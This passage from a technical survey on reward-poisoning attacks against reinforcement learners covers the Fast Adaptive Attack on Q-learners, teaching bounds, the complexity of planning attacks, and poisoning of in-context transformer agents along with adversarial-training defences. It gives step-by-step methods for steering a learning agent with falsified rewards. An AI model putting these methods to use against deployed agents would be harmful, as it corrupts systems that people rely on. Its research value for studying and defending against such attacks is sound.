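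Bandits don't have this problem, since a random choice can reach any arm directly. Foster and Rakhlin note that random exploration gives a bandit algorithm regret of order $T^{2/3}$, which is worse than the best possible $\sqrt{T}$ but still useful. In an MDP, random exploration can be disastrous. Their example is a "combination lock", in which one action leads to the next state, the other ends the attempt, and the only reward comes at the end of the sequence. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes a similar lock in which a Q-learner's table starts at zero and stays there until the learner guesses half an episode's actions correctly. If that takes ten choices between two actions, random guessing succeeds in one episode in 1,024 on average.

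The wait is short when the learner can reach the important states in a few exploratory actions. In an example from *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022), the chance that an episode contains the one informative experience is $(\epsilon/A)^h$, where $A$ is the number of available actions and $h$ is the number of exploratory actions needed in a row. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $A = 2$, the chance is 1 in 20 when $h = 1$ and 1 in 160,000 when $h = 4$.

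The importance of the delay also depends on the attacker's goal. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues judge an attack only by the victim's behaviour in states that the target policy visits. By that standard, the attack on the chain needs no corruption, because a victim that starts next to the goal and moves right already follows the target policy. The thousands of steps are needed only to change a Q-table entry that the victim almost never uses. The delay would matter more to an attacker who wanted to plant a behaviour for a rare situation and then bring that situation about.

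### An attacker who sees the Q-table

Luring the victim to the left end would avoid the wait, but a fixed attack cannot do this. Any permanent reward for moving left would also teach the victim to keep moving left, which contradicts the target policy. The attacker has to reward one behaviour first and then another, and needs to know when to switch.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues therefore let the false reward depend on the whole attack state,

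$$\xi_t = (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, r_t, Q_t),$$

which consists of the victim's current state, its action, the next state, the true reward and the victim's Q-table. The attacker is white-box with respect to both the environment and the learner, and only their future randomness is unknown. The attack cost is again the expected number of steps off target,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \mathbf{1}\big[Q_t \notin \mathcal{Q}^\dagger\big],$$

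where $\mathcal{Q}^\dagger$ is the set of tables that favour the target policy. This cost measures time, and the size of the false rewards enters only through the limit $\Delta$ on each one.

*Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) applies the same idea to repeated games. A player who knows that its opponents use Q-learning treats their Q-tables as part of the game's state and plans how to exploit those opponents. The tables hold continuous numbers, so the method rounds them to a manageable set of values.

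With the Q-table in view, the attacker can calculate exactly what a false reward will do. If the victim's latest experience would move an entry to $q$, and the attacker wants it at $\ell$, the required change in the reward is

$$\delta = \frac{\ell - q}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the victim's learning rate. Take a victim with a learning rate of 0.9 and a table of zeros that moves right from the start and collects 0.9, the goal's reward minus the cost of moving. Its entry for "right" would rise to 0.81. To push this just below the zero for "left", say to −0.01, the attacker must lower the reward by $0.82/0.9 \approx 0.91$. The victim then prefers to go left.

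### The Fast Adaptive Attack

Seeing the Q-table is not enough if the attacker uses these calculations greedily, teaching the target action in whatever state the victim is in. On the chain, this would reinforce moving right near the goal and keep the victim away from the left end. The attacker would wait just as long as before, and would never succeed if the victim never explored.

The Fast Adaptive Attack of Zhang and colleagues adds a plan for moving the victim around:

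1. The attacker ranks the target states, those in which it wants a particular action, by their distance from the start, with the farthest first.
2. It finds the first state on the list where the victim does not yet prefer the target action.
3. In states that it has not yet taught, it sets rewards so that the victim prefers the quickest route to that state. In states that it has taught, it protects the target action.
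4. When the victim arrives, the attacker sets the rewards so that the target action gets the highest entry, then returns to step 2.

On the chain, the attacker first teaches the victim to go left everywhere. After fixing "left" at the left end, it teaches "right" in the next state, then in the one after that, and so on back to the start. The order matters because if the attacker fixed "right" in the second state first, the victim would turn around there and could reach the left end only by exploring.

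Farthest-first can still leave the victim stuck. Once the victim prefers "left" at the left end, it keeps walking into the wall until it explores, which takes 20 steps on average, or until the episode ends. In the other states, it still has the temporary lesson to go left. An attacker who plans ahead can avoid this by letting the victim move right out of the left end and punishing that move. The punishment makes "left" the preferred action there, but by then the victim has already moved to the next state.

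### When the attack is fast

Zhang and colleagues prove that the cost of the Fast Adaptive Attack is at most

$$k\,\frac{|S||A|H}{1-\epsilon} + \frac{|A|}{1-\epsilon}\left(\frac{|A|}{\epsilon}\right)^{k} D_\epsilon,$$

where $k$ is the number of target states, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $H$ is the maximum length of an episode. $D_\epsilon$ is the longest average journey between any two states when the victim follows the quickest route but still explores.

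The first term covers time spent correcting the victim's preferences. The second covers travel time, which grows exponentially with $k$ because each taught state may send the victim the wrong way, like the wall in the chain. With two actions and 10 percent exploration, each additional target state multiplies this term by 20. Three target states give a factor of 8,000, and ten give about 10 trillion.

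For the bound to be polynomial in the number of states, $k$ can therefore grow no faster than $\log|S|$. If $k = \ln|S|$, the factor $20^k$ is about $|S|^3$. Journeys must also be reasonably short. In grid worlds, where the victim can retrace its steps, $D_\epsilon$ grows at most as the square of the number of states.

The other condition is that the attacker's limit never prevents it from giving the reward it wants. The size of this reward depends heavily on the learning rate. Suppose the victim has already learned the true values in the state next to the goal, 0.900 for "right" and 0.539 for "left". Reversing this preference in one update, with a margin of 0.01, requires changing the reward by 0.41 if the learning rate is 0.9 and by 3.7 if it is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues used a rate of 0.9 in their experiments on Q-tables. This rate is unusually high and lets one false reward almost overwrite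 an entry, so their results favour attacks that reverse the victim's preferences quickly.

Even with unlimited rewards, some environments resist fast attacks. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, study a teacher who sees the Q-table and wants the victim to learn a chosen policy as soon as possible. The mathematics is the same whether the teacher is helpful or malicious. They compare teachers with different amounts of control:

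| What the teacher controls | Steps needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| States, actions and rewards | $S$ |
| States and rewards | $S(A-1)$ |
| Rewards, and which of the possible next states occurs | of order $SAH\left(\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}\right)^{D}$ |
| Rewards only | at most of order $SAH\left(\frac{1}{p_{\min}(1-\epsilon)}\right)^{D}$ |

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $D$ is the smallest number of moves needed to reach the most remote state, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. A teacher who can invent whole experiences needs only one per state. If the victim chooses its own actions, the teacher needs at most $A-1$ visits per state, because it may have to make every other action look worse in turn. The exponential term appears only when the victim must move through the real environment. In this setting, state transitions are therefore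 a much greater obstacle than the victim's updates or its choice of actions.

The worst case is a corridor in which any wrong move ends the useful part of the episode. Suppose it has ten steps, two actions and reliable transitions, and the victim takes its less preferred action 10 percent of the time. A victim steered to prefer the right action at every step gets through once every $1/0.9^{10} \approx 2.9$ episodes on average, compared with once every 10 billion for a victim that prefers the wrong action at every step. But if the right action works only half the time, even the steered victim needs about 2,900 episodes for each successful trip, and the teacher may need many trips.

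Exploration helps a fixed attack but hinders an adaptive one. A fixed attack depends on exploration to bring the victim to remote states, whereas an adaptive attacker who steers the victim loses an episode whenever a random action takes it off the route. A learner that never explores is therefore the easiest to steer, although a fixed attack on the chain could not poison it at all.

Zhang, Bharti and colleagues also prove that finding the fastest sequence of lessons for a given environment is NP-hard, so the attacker may have to settle for a reasonably fast one. They leave open how long teaching takes when rewards must stay between fixed limits, as star ratings do.

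### Speed at equal limits

On the five-state chain, the Fast Adaptive Attack needed an average of 30.4 steps, compared with 9,430 for the fixed attack. An adaptive attack that Zhang and colleagues refined with reinforcement learning needed 13. Observing the victim accounts for only part of this difference, because the adaptive attacks could also change each reward by up to 1, while the fixed attack's limit was 0.2.

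Zhang and colleagues also compared attacks at equal limits of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. To make the comparison fairer, they used reinforcement learning to search for good fixed attacks too. A higher limit helped the fixed attacks only slightly, presumably because a larger false reward at the left end has no effect until the victim gets there. The adaptive attacks improved greatly, and at a limit of 1 they were still far more effective than the fixed ones.

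At a limit of 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the fixed ones because of the rewards in the chain. Moving right from the start still earns 0.8 after the attacker has lowered that reward as far as possible. Moving left gives a reward of -0.1, which the attacker can raise only to 0. The victim can then at best turn around and collect the goal's reward two steps later. That reward is at most 1 with the attacker's help, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth at most 0.81. This leaves the attacker almost no room to make the detour attractive, so seeing the Q-table is of little use.

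In another experiment, the limit was 2 for every attack and the chains had between 3 and 12 states. The cost of the best fixed attack that the search found grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew linearly. Linear growth is better than the theorem guarantees here, because the attacker specified an action in every state, so $k$ grew with the length of the chain. The bound evidently overestimates how often taught states hinder the attack.

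The claim that adaptive attacks are exponentially faster holds when the target states are remote, the victim explores at random, and the attacker can change rewards by enough to redirect it. A fixed attack need not be slow if the victim explores more systematically. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues note that Q-learners with an uncertainty bonus can find a nearly optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps, and this applies to a poisoned environment as much as to a clean one. They add that such guarantees do not depend on the distance to remote states because those states hardly affect the policy's total reward. An attacker who wants the victim to take a particular action in a remote state may still have to wait.

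### Learning how to attack

The Fast Adaptive Attack follows a rule that people designed. An attacker can also use reinforcement learning to search for a better rule, as with false observations. In this case, the state is the attack state and the action is the false reward. Zhang and colleagues did this with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

The original cost is a poor guide for such a search, because it is 1 on every step until the whole target policy is in place and gives no credit for partial progress. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with

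$$\rho(\xi_t) = \sum_{s}\Big[\max_{a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)} Q_t(s,a) - Q_t(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) + m\Big]_+,$$

where the sum runs over the target states, $m$ is a small margin and $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This falls as each target action catches up with its strongest rival. TD3 trained on up to 5,000 simulated attacks of 1,000 steps each, so the attacker needed a copy of the victim and its environment to practise on.

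Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on chains of 6 and 12 states and on a ten-by-ten grid with two different target policies. In all four tests, TD3 alone failed to teach the full target policy. It taught the target actions in states the victim visited often but missed the others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the attacker had the same trouble exploring as its victim. TD3 explores by adding random noise to each false reward, and noise is unlikely to lead a victim across a grid to a particular cell. If the victim never reaches that cell, the attacker can't learn the value of steering it there.

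TD3 did much better when it started from the Fast Adaptive Attack and learned a correction to add to each of its rewards. That attack already brought the victim to every target state, so TD3 only had to find faster ways to do it. How much TD3 could improve on the attack depended on the layout of the target policy. In both grid tests, the target actions formed a path, so a victim that entered at the start would walk from one target state to the next without further steering.

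The Fast Adaptive Attack goes first to the state farthest from the start. For one of the two policies, the path began in that corner, so the attack happened to start in the best place, and refining it with TD3 improved it only a little. For the other policy, the corner was in the middle of the path, and refinement cut the attack from about 1,000 steps to about 500. Ranking states by distance is reasonable, but it ignores where the victim will go after each lesson.

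The same method can work against neural networks, though the attack state must then include the network's parameters and its stored experiences. Zhang and colleagues tried it on a DQN agent that had learned to balance a pole on a cart. To keep the attack state small, they froze all but the last layer of the agent's network. The agent received a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stayed up. A simple fixed attack subtracted 1.1 from that reward, leaving -0.1. The learned attack made the agent's performance collapse much faster than the fixed attack did. The agent was already trained and the attacker wanted only to make it perform badly, so there was no remote state to reach.

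### Agents that learn without changing their parameters

Some agents keep their parameters fixed after training but still learn from experience. An in-context learner, for example, is a neural network that receives the record of its past actions and rewards as part of its input and uses it to choose its next action. An attacker can poison this learning during deployment by falsifying rewards in the record, which can mislead the agent without changing its parameters.

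Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, studied such attacks on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a network trained on many tasks to predict the best action from a record of earlier actions. Most experiments ran for 500 rounds on bandits with five arms, each with a random mean reward between 0 and 1. The attacker could falsify a random 10, 20 or 40 percent of the rewards.

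The non-adaptive attacker added a fixed amount to each arm's rewards. The adaptive attacker was itself a transformer that used the victim's earlier actions and the true rewards to choose each false reward. It had no access to the victim's parameters. Both attackers learned by trial and error to reduce the victim's true total reward, with a penalty for exceeding a budget.

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tried adversarial training as a defence. They ran the victim on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. After every round, they trained the attackers to do more damage and the victim to predict the truly best arm from the poisoned record. They trained separate victims against non-adaptive and adaptive attackers, then tested each victim against attackers from other training runs.

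The table shows average regret over 500 rounds, so lower numbers are better for the victim. Choosing arms at random would give about 167. The attackers in the first row were trained against Thompson sampling, and those in the other rows were trained against adversarially trained transformers.

| Victim | No attack | Fixed, 10% | Adaptive, 10% | Fixed, 40% | Adaptive, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
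| Thompson sampling | 9 | 27 | 91 | 94 | 104 |
| Transformer, no adversarial training | 12 | 22 | 60 | 62 | 98 |
| Transformer trained against fixed attacks | 12–14 | 14 | 45 | 23 | 88 |
| Transformer trained against adaptive attacks | 17–21 | 20 | 22 | 38 | 37 |

Against Thompson sampling, adapting to the learner's state helped most when the attacker could falsify few rewards. When the attacker could falsify 10 percent of rewards, the adaptive attack caused more than three times as much regret as the fixed one. At 40 percent, the difference was well within the variation between runs, which was large for all the adaptive attacks.

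The budget and the share of false rewards help to explain why the fixed attack was weak. The budget allowed changes with a total length of about 3. If the attacker uses all of it to lower the best arm's rewards, but only 10 percent of them are false, the arm's average falls by 0.3, which is often too little to make another arm look better. At 40 percent the average falls by 1.2, which is more than any possible gap between two arms, so an adaptive attack can add little. The adaptive attacker may also have gained by making a few very large changes, because the budget was a penalty on average changes and not a strict limit on each reward. The comparison therefore isolates the value of watching the victim less cleanly than the equal-limit tests on the chain do.

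Adversarial training worked well against the kind of attack the victim had trained on. With 40 percent of rewards falsified, training against fixed attacks cut regret under a fixed attack from 62 to 23, but regret under an adaptive attack remained at 88. Training against adaptive attacks lowered that figure to 37. Victims trained this way did somewhat worse against fixed attacks than victims trained on fixed attacks, and their average regret without an attack was also higher.

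The defence also needs a reliable source of correct answers during training. In a separate experiment with fixed attacks on 40 percent of rewards, Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30 percent of the best actions in the training data with second-best ones. Regret under attack rose from 24 to 41.

They also tested fixed attacks in a small MDP, a five-by-five grid with one goal worth 1 and another worth 2. With 40 percent of rewards open to attack, the ordinary transformer's average total reward fell from 307 to 144 under an attacker trained against it. The adversarially trained version earned 267 without an attack and 242 under its own attacker. Ordinary Q-learning, which had 100 episodes to learn each task, seemed almost immune, earning 226 without an attack and 225 under an attacker trained against it. But that attacker had only 5 rounds of training, compared with 300 for the transformers'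 attackers. An attack trained on the adversarially trained transformer, and never on Q-learning, reduced Q-learning's reward to 198.

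## What planning an attack requires

The Fast Adaptive Attack requires the attacker to read the victim's Q-table, calculate how each false reward will change it, and know how to reach every state. Finding the best possible attack, not just a fast one, also requires an estimate of what will happen after the plan ends, a way to account for the remaining budget, and enough computing time to compare the alternatives. An attacker can often meet these requirements against a small victim with a fixed policy, but planning against a large victim that is still learning is much harder.

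### The size of the attack state

The attack state has to include everything that affects what happens next. For a victim on the five-state chain, that includes a Q-table of eight numbers, one for each of the two actions in the four states before the goal. On the ten-by-ten grid, the Q-table has about 400 numbers. If the victim is a neural network with a million parameters, the attack state includes all of them, and the training algorithm may add one or two more numbers per parameter, such as running averages of past gradients.

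An attacker who plans exactly needs a value for every possible attack state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of entries in the victim's Q-table. If the attacker rounds each Q-value to one of ten levels, there are $10^8$ possible tables for the chain and about $10^{400}$ for the grid. The same rounding gives the network $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Only the chain has few enough possibilities for exact planning. Against larger victims the attacker has to approximate, for example by training a neural network to choose the false rewards, as Zhang, Ma and colleagues did with TD3.

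Sometimes a short summary of the victim's state is enough to plan an attack. UCB bases each choice on the round number and on each arm's average reward and number of pulls. With ten arms, that is 21 numbers, however many rounds the learner has played.

### Errors in the attacker's models

The attacker also needs to know how likely each next state or data item is. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard prove a limit on how much an attacker loses by planning with estimated probabilities. Let $C$ be the largest possible cost of one step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. The attacker's total discounted cost is then higher than the best possible by at most

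$$\frac{\gamma\, C\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The formula is based on how a single error affects future cost. The estimate puts a probability of $\varepsilon/2$ on the wrong outcomes, and a wrong outcome can change the total future cost by at most $C/(1-\gamma)$, starting one step later. The error can recur at every step, which multiplies the limit by another $1/(1-\gamma)$. The limit also doubles because the attacker may underestimate the cost of the chosen plan and overestimate the cost of the best one.

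With $C = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 0.9 and the largest possible total cost is 10. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 raises the limit to 99 and the largest possible total cost to 100, so the limit guarantees almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that limits of this kind count some errors more than once, because probability that has already gone to the wrong place cannot go wrong again. Their correction, doubled for the same reason as before, gives

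$$2\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}\right]$$

when $C = 1$. This is about 66 for $\gamma = 0.99$, which is better than 99 but still a weak guarantee.

The error falls slowly as data are added. For a stream with 100 possible items, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard prove a formula that guarantees $\varepsilon \le 0.01$ with 95 percent confidence after about 1.5 million samples. With $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 percent of the maximum would take about 14 billion samples.

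Their attackers had only 1,000 items in advance on the real datasets, used the same discount factor, and still often matched an attacker who knew the whole stream. The formula covers the worst case, in which one wrong prediction has permanent consequences. In Lobel and Parr's example, one state gives a reward of 1 forever and another gives 0 forever. The model wrongly includes a small chance of falling from the first state into the second. In a stream of independent items, a badly predicted item changes the victim's model only slightly, and the attacker can correct the plan at the next step. The worst case is more relevant to an MDP where one wrong move ends the episode.

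The attack in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) requires knowing only which states each action can lead to, not how likely each state is.

An attack can also go wrong if the attacker misjudges how the victim updates. Suppose an attacker wants to raise a Q-value from 0 to 0.5 in one update and believes that the learning rate is 0.5. If the next state's entries are all zero, the attacker arranges a reward of 1. If the true rate is 0.1, the entry rises only to 0.1. An attacker who can see the Q-table will work out the true rate and send a larger reward next time, but one who cannot see it may move on to the next state too early. A network that trains on random batches of stored experience is harder to predict, even for an attacker who knows all its settings, because the attacker doesn't know which batch it will draw next.

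### How far ahead to plan

With a discount factor of 0.99, the costs beyond step $h$ carry a share $0.99^h$ of the total weight. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard used horizons of 20, 80 and 100 steps, which leave out 82, 45 and 37 percent of the weight. The 80-step planner still matched the attacker who knew the future.

Those later costs matter to the current choice only to the extent that the choice affects them. If a learner moves 1 percent of the way towards each item, an item's effect shrinks by 1 percent per step, on top of the discount factor of 0.99. The share of its discounted effect that falls beyond step $h$ is then $(0.99 \times 0.99)^h$.

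| Attack horizon | Discounted weight beyond it | One item's discounted effect beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 82% | 67% |
| 80 steps | 45% | 20% |
| 100 steps | 37% | 13% |

This only roughly describes the experiments, since logistic regression doesn't forget at a constant rate, but it fits the poor results of the 20-step planner.

An attacker can also plan a few steps and add an estimate of all the costs that will follow, called a terminal value. For the one-parameter learner, whose attacker wants $w$ to be 1, the exact terminal value has a simple form. An attacker who looks only one step ahead should minimize

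$$10\,(w_{t+1}-1)^2 + a_t^2 + 17.4\,(w_{t+1}-1.38)^2.$$

The last term is the total later cost above the unavoidable 0.909 per step, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice. The attack starts with an item of 2.67 and settles at 0.909, as does the plan with an unlimited horizon. The weighted greedy attack of Margiotta and colleagues uses a cruder substitute for this term, so it settles at the same value but starts with an item of 5.

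An exact terminal value makes any horizon of at least one step sufficient, as *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) explains for a driving system. Real estimates have errors. If the largest error is $e$, the loss from planning $H$ steps ahead is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^H e}{1-\gamma^H},$$

a result that *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) proves for planning in general. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible total is 100 and the estimate is always within 1 of the truth. The limit is 198 for one step, 9.0 for 20 steps and 1.6 for 80. With no terminal value at all, $e$ can be as large as 100, and even the 80-step limit is 162.

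A terminal value therefore makes up for a short planning horizon if it ranks the situations at the end of the plan roughly correctly. The attacker usually has to learn this value by simulating the victim, and the estimate is likely to be least accurate for situations that the simulations rarely reach.

A longer horizon does not compensate for a bad model of the environment. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) cites a bound that combines the two kinds of error. If the largest possible total is $C/(1-\gamma)$, model error contributes $\gamma C\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the bound at every horizon, the same amount as in the formula of Zhang, Zhu and Lessard.

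### Keeping count of the budget

An attacker who may corrupt 10 of a victim's 100 updates has about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ schedules to choose from. Trying them all at a thousand simulated runs per second would take about 550 years. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), which attacks driving policies, formulates the choice of schedule much as Lin and colleagues did.

The attacker can avoid listing schedules by making the remaining budget part of the attack state. *Timing is Everything* (2022) does this for agents that may intervene only a limited number of times, using a counter that starts at the limit and falls by one with each intervention. The attacker then works backwards from the last step.

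Suppose a game has three frames left. Each frame is critical with probability 0.2, and the attacker sees whether it is before deciding. Altering a critical frame does 5 units of damage, and altering an ordinary one does 1. Let $V_t(z)$ be the expected damage from step $t$ onwards with $z$ alterations left. If $d$ is the damage available in the current frame, then

$$V_t(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{\,d + V_{t+1}(z-1),\; V_{t+1}(z)\,\}\big].$$

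At the last step there is no reason to save an alteration, so its value is $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8$. At the second step, an attacker with one alteration left should let an ordinary frame pass, because altering it gains 1 and waiting is worth 1.8. With one alteration left, the value at this step is $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1.8 = 2.44$. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Alterations left | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 | Value at step 3 |
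|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95 | 2.44 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 4.37 | 3.60 | 1.80 |

With two alterations left at the second step, the attacker should alter even an ordinary frame, because only one alteration can be used at the last step. The expected total damage is then $1 + 1.8 = 2.8$ units. The best decision about the same frame at the same step therefore depends on how many alterations are left. An attacker with one alteration who always uses it on the first frame can expect only 1.8 units of damage, compared with 2.95 for the best plan.

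For 100 steps and 10 corruptions, this method computes about 1,100 values instead of checking $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ schedules. But real attacks also change what happens later, so it must compute that many values for each state of the environment and the victim. Tracking the budget adds little difficulty if the rest of the attack state is small, but it doesn't make planning feasible if the rest is already too large.

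A limit on the total size of the changes can be much harder to handle than a limit on their number. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies agents that must never exceed a budget, and the same mathematics applies to an attacker. The paper proves that finding the best plan is NP-complete even with one state and two actions, because the knapsack problem is a special case. If the possible changes have sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination has a different total, and 30 steps give more than a billion totals to track.

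The problem becomes easy again when the sizes of the attacker's changes can add up to only a few possible totals. An attacker who measures every change in hundredths of the budget has only 101 totals to consider. McMahan and Zhu give an efficient method for sizes with few digits. For other sizes, they give an approximate method that may slightly exceed the budget. A budget that applies only on average is also easier to plan for, but the attacker may exceed it in a given run.

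### When an optimal attack is easy to compute

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, show that an attacker can compute the best attack on a fixed policy efficiently. They divide each time step into four moments at which the attacker may intervene:

1. Before the victim observes anything, the attacker may change the environment's state.
2. The attacker may change the victim's observation.
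3. After the victim chooses an action, the attacker may replace it.
4. The attacker may change the reward.

Each moment becomes a separate step in the attacker's own MDP. Its state records what has happened so far within the current time step, and its discount factor is $\gamma^{1/4}$, so that four of its steps discount the future as much as one step of the original. With 100 states, 100 possible observations, 4 actions and 3 possible rewards, there are

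$$100 + 10{,}000 + 40{,}000 + 120{,}000 = 170{,}100$$

attack states. Standard planning methods can handle this many, and their running time is polynomial in the size of the original MDP.

The result requires the victim to follow a fixed policy that depends only on its current observation. If the attacker changes rewards, there must also be finitely many possible rewards. The attacker must see the true state and everything that passes between the victim and the environment. An attacker who also knows the MDP and the policy can plan the attack in advance, and one who doesn't can learn it from a polynomial number of trials.

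Separating the four moments also helps when the environment is linear in a set of features. In the attack MDP that Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, each transition multiplies the victim's policy by the environment's transition probabilities, so the product is quadratic even if both are linear. With the moments separated, each step involves only one of them, so the attack MDP stays linear and efficient methods for linear MDPs apply.

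McMahan and colleagues computed attacks on a victim that crosses a ten-by-ten grid with patches of lava. The attacker could intervene only in two corners. Over 20 steps, the victim's total reward was 3 without an attack, 0 when the attacker could move the victim, −100 when the attacker could falsify the victim's position, and −160 when the attacker could replace the victim's actions.

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, which can be enormous. An Atari frame of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about $10^{17{,}000}$ possible values. No one can plan exactly over that many states, so attackers of such agents use approximations like PA-AD.

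Defending can be harder than attacking. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations.

### Victims that remember or keep learning

McMahan and colleagues show that when the attack state includes the victim's memory, planning time remains polynomial in the size of the victim's policy, written as a table with an action for every possible memory. If the victim remembers its last five observations, and each can take 100 values, that table has $10^{10}$ rows.

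A learning victim's parameters are also a kind of memory, so the same construction works in principle. The attack's state space must then include every possible setting of the parameters, and even the ten-by-ten grid had far too many to list. A better method might avoid listing them all, but proofs rule this out for some learners.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) studies a repeated game between a learner and an "optimizer" who knows exactly how the learner works. The learner uses multiplicative weights, a no-regret algorithm that makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{\eta S}$, where $S$ is the total payoff the action would have earned so far. With $\eta = 0.1$ and two actions, a 10-point lead gives the better action a 73 percent probability. The optimizer can accept low rewards now to change these totals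 and earn higher ones later.

Assos and colleagues prove that, for some constant $c > 0$, no polynomial-time method can always come within $cT$ of the optimizer's best total reward over $T$ rounds unless P = NP, which would mean that every NP-complete problem has an efficient solution. Such a method would also find good solutions to a version of the travelling salesman problem. The problem is easy if the learning rate is zero, because the learner no longer reacts.

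*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this to a broad class of learners that rarely choose actions whose total payoff has fallen far behind. In the games it constructs, the optimizer first spends rounds making an option attractive to the learner and then collects a reward from it. Some pairs of options are incompatible, and if the optimizer prepares both, the learner takes other actions that limit the reward. Finding a good plan therefore requires finding a large set of compatible options, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Planning is no easier when the optimizer can randomize.

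When one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, planning is almost unnecessary. In every round, an optimizer that makes the best response to the learner's current probabilities earns at least the value of the game, which is the amount it could guarantee itself against any opponent. The learner's regret limits how much more any other plan can earn. If the regret is at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, this greedy optimizer comes within 100 of the best possible total, or 0.01 per round. This result requires every round to be the same game, which is not true of an MDP such as the video service.

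These hardness results do not directly apply to data poisoning. The optimizer can influence the learner only through its moves in a fixed game, while an attacker who can rewrite rewards has much more control. The rule that Jun and colleagues use against $\epsilon$-greedy needs no planning. The proofs also concern specially constructed games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds. Assos and colleagues mention efficient methods for games with two actions per player and for learners with a short memory.

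Zhang, Zhu and Lessard needed about five minutes of planning per item, but that time depended on their software and processor, and better ones would reduce it. Slow planning in an experiment is therefore not evidence of NP-hardness. Even when planning is NP-hard, an attacker may still find a plan that is good enough for a particular victim.

### Attackers who see only part of the victim

An attacker who cannot see the victim's Q-table has to infer it from behaviour. Suppose the victim chooses between left and right and explores with probability 0.1 by picking at random, so it takes its preferred action 95 percent of the time. If the attacker starts with no idea which action the victim prefers, then after seeing it go left once, the attacker can be 95 percent sure that it prefers left. If the victim goes left again in the same state and its preference hasn't changed, the probability rises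 to 99.7 percent.

The attacker soon knows which entry is higher, but not by how much, because the victim's actions look the same whether the gap is small or large. With a learning rate of 0.5, closing a gap of 0.1 by lowering the higher entry takes a reward change of 0.2, while closing a gap of 1 takes a change of 2.

To plan exactly under this uncertainty, the attacker needs a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible situation. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) uses belief states for a defender who sees only altered observations, and they also work for an attacker. The attacker plans over beliefs as if they were ordinary states, but for the five-state chain with rounded Q-values, a single belief consists of $10^8$ probabilities. Even finding a nearly optimal rule that reacts only to the latest observation is NP-hard in general,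 the result McMahan and colleagues use to prove that defence is hard.

In practice, attackers usually replace the belief with a single best guess. AdvBandit, for instance, treats its substitute model as if it were the victim. According to *Learning to Attack* (2026), AdvBandit's guarantee of success holds only if the contexts are vulnerable enough, on average, to outweigh the substitute's error. That error is of order $\sqrt{d/W}$, where $d$ measures the substitute's complexity and $W$ is the number of recent choices it learns from. Using four times as many choices would halve the error if the victim stayed the same, but the victim has changed since it made the older choices.

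## Poisoning deep reinforcement learners in unknown environments

An attacker who poisons a deep reinforcement learner can rarely plan exactly. Sun and colleagues designed an attack that has to cope with the three difficulties they name: missing future data, dependent samples and unknown dynamics. Unknown dynamics make the other two worse, because an attacker needs a model of the environment to predict the victim's future games. Their attacker cannot try out actions in the environment and learns about it only by watching the victim.

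### A chain of bilevel problems

The victim learns in rounds. In round $j$ it plays some games with its current policy $\pi_j$, which gives it data $O_j$ consisting of states, actions and rewards, and then it updates the policy. The attacker sees $O_j$ before the update and may replace it with altered data $\check O_j$. In round $k$ of $K$, the attacker faces the following problem:

$$\begin{aligned}
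\min_{\check O_k,\ldots,\check O_K}\;& \sum_{j=k}^{K} \lambda_j\, L_A(\pi_{j+1})\\
\text{subject to}\;& \pi_{j+1} \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_j, \check O_j) \quad\text{for every } j \ge k,\\
& U(O_j, \check O_j) \le \epsilon \quad\text{for every } j \ge k,\\
& \text{at most } C \text{ of the } K \text{ rounds are corrupted.}
\end{aligned}$$

$L_A$ is the attacker's loss, either the victim's true return or the distance between its policy and a target policy. The weights $\lambda_j$ set how much each round matters. $J$ is the objective the victim maximizes in its update, and $U$ measures the size of a corruption. For rewards, $U$ is the root-mean-square change, so $\epsilon$ is roughly the typical change to one reward.

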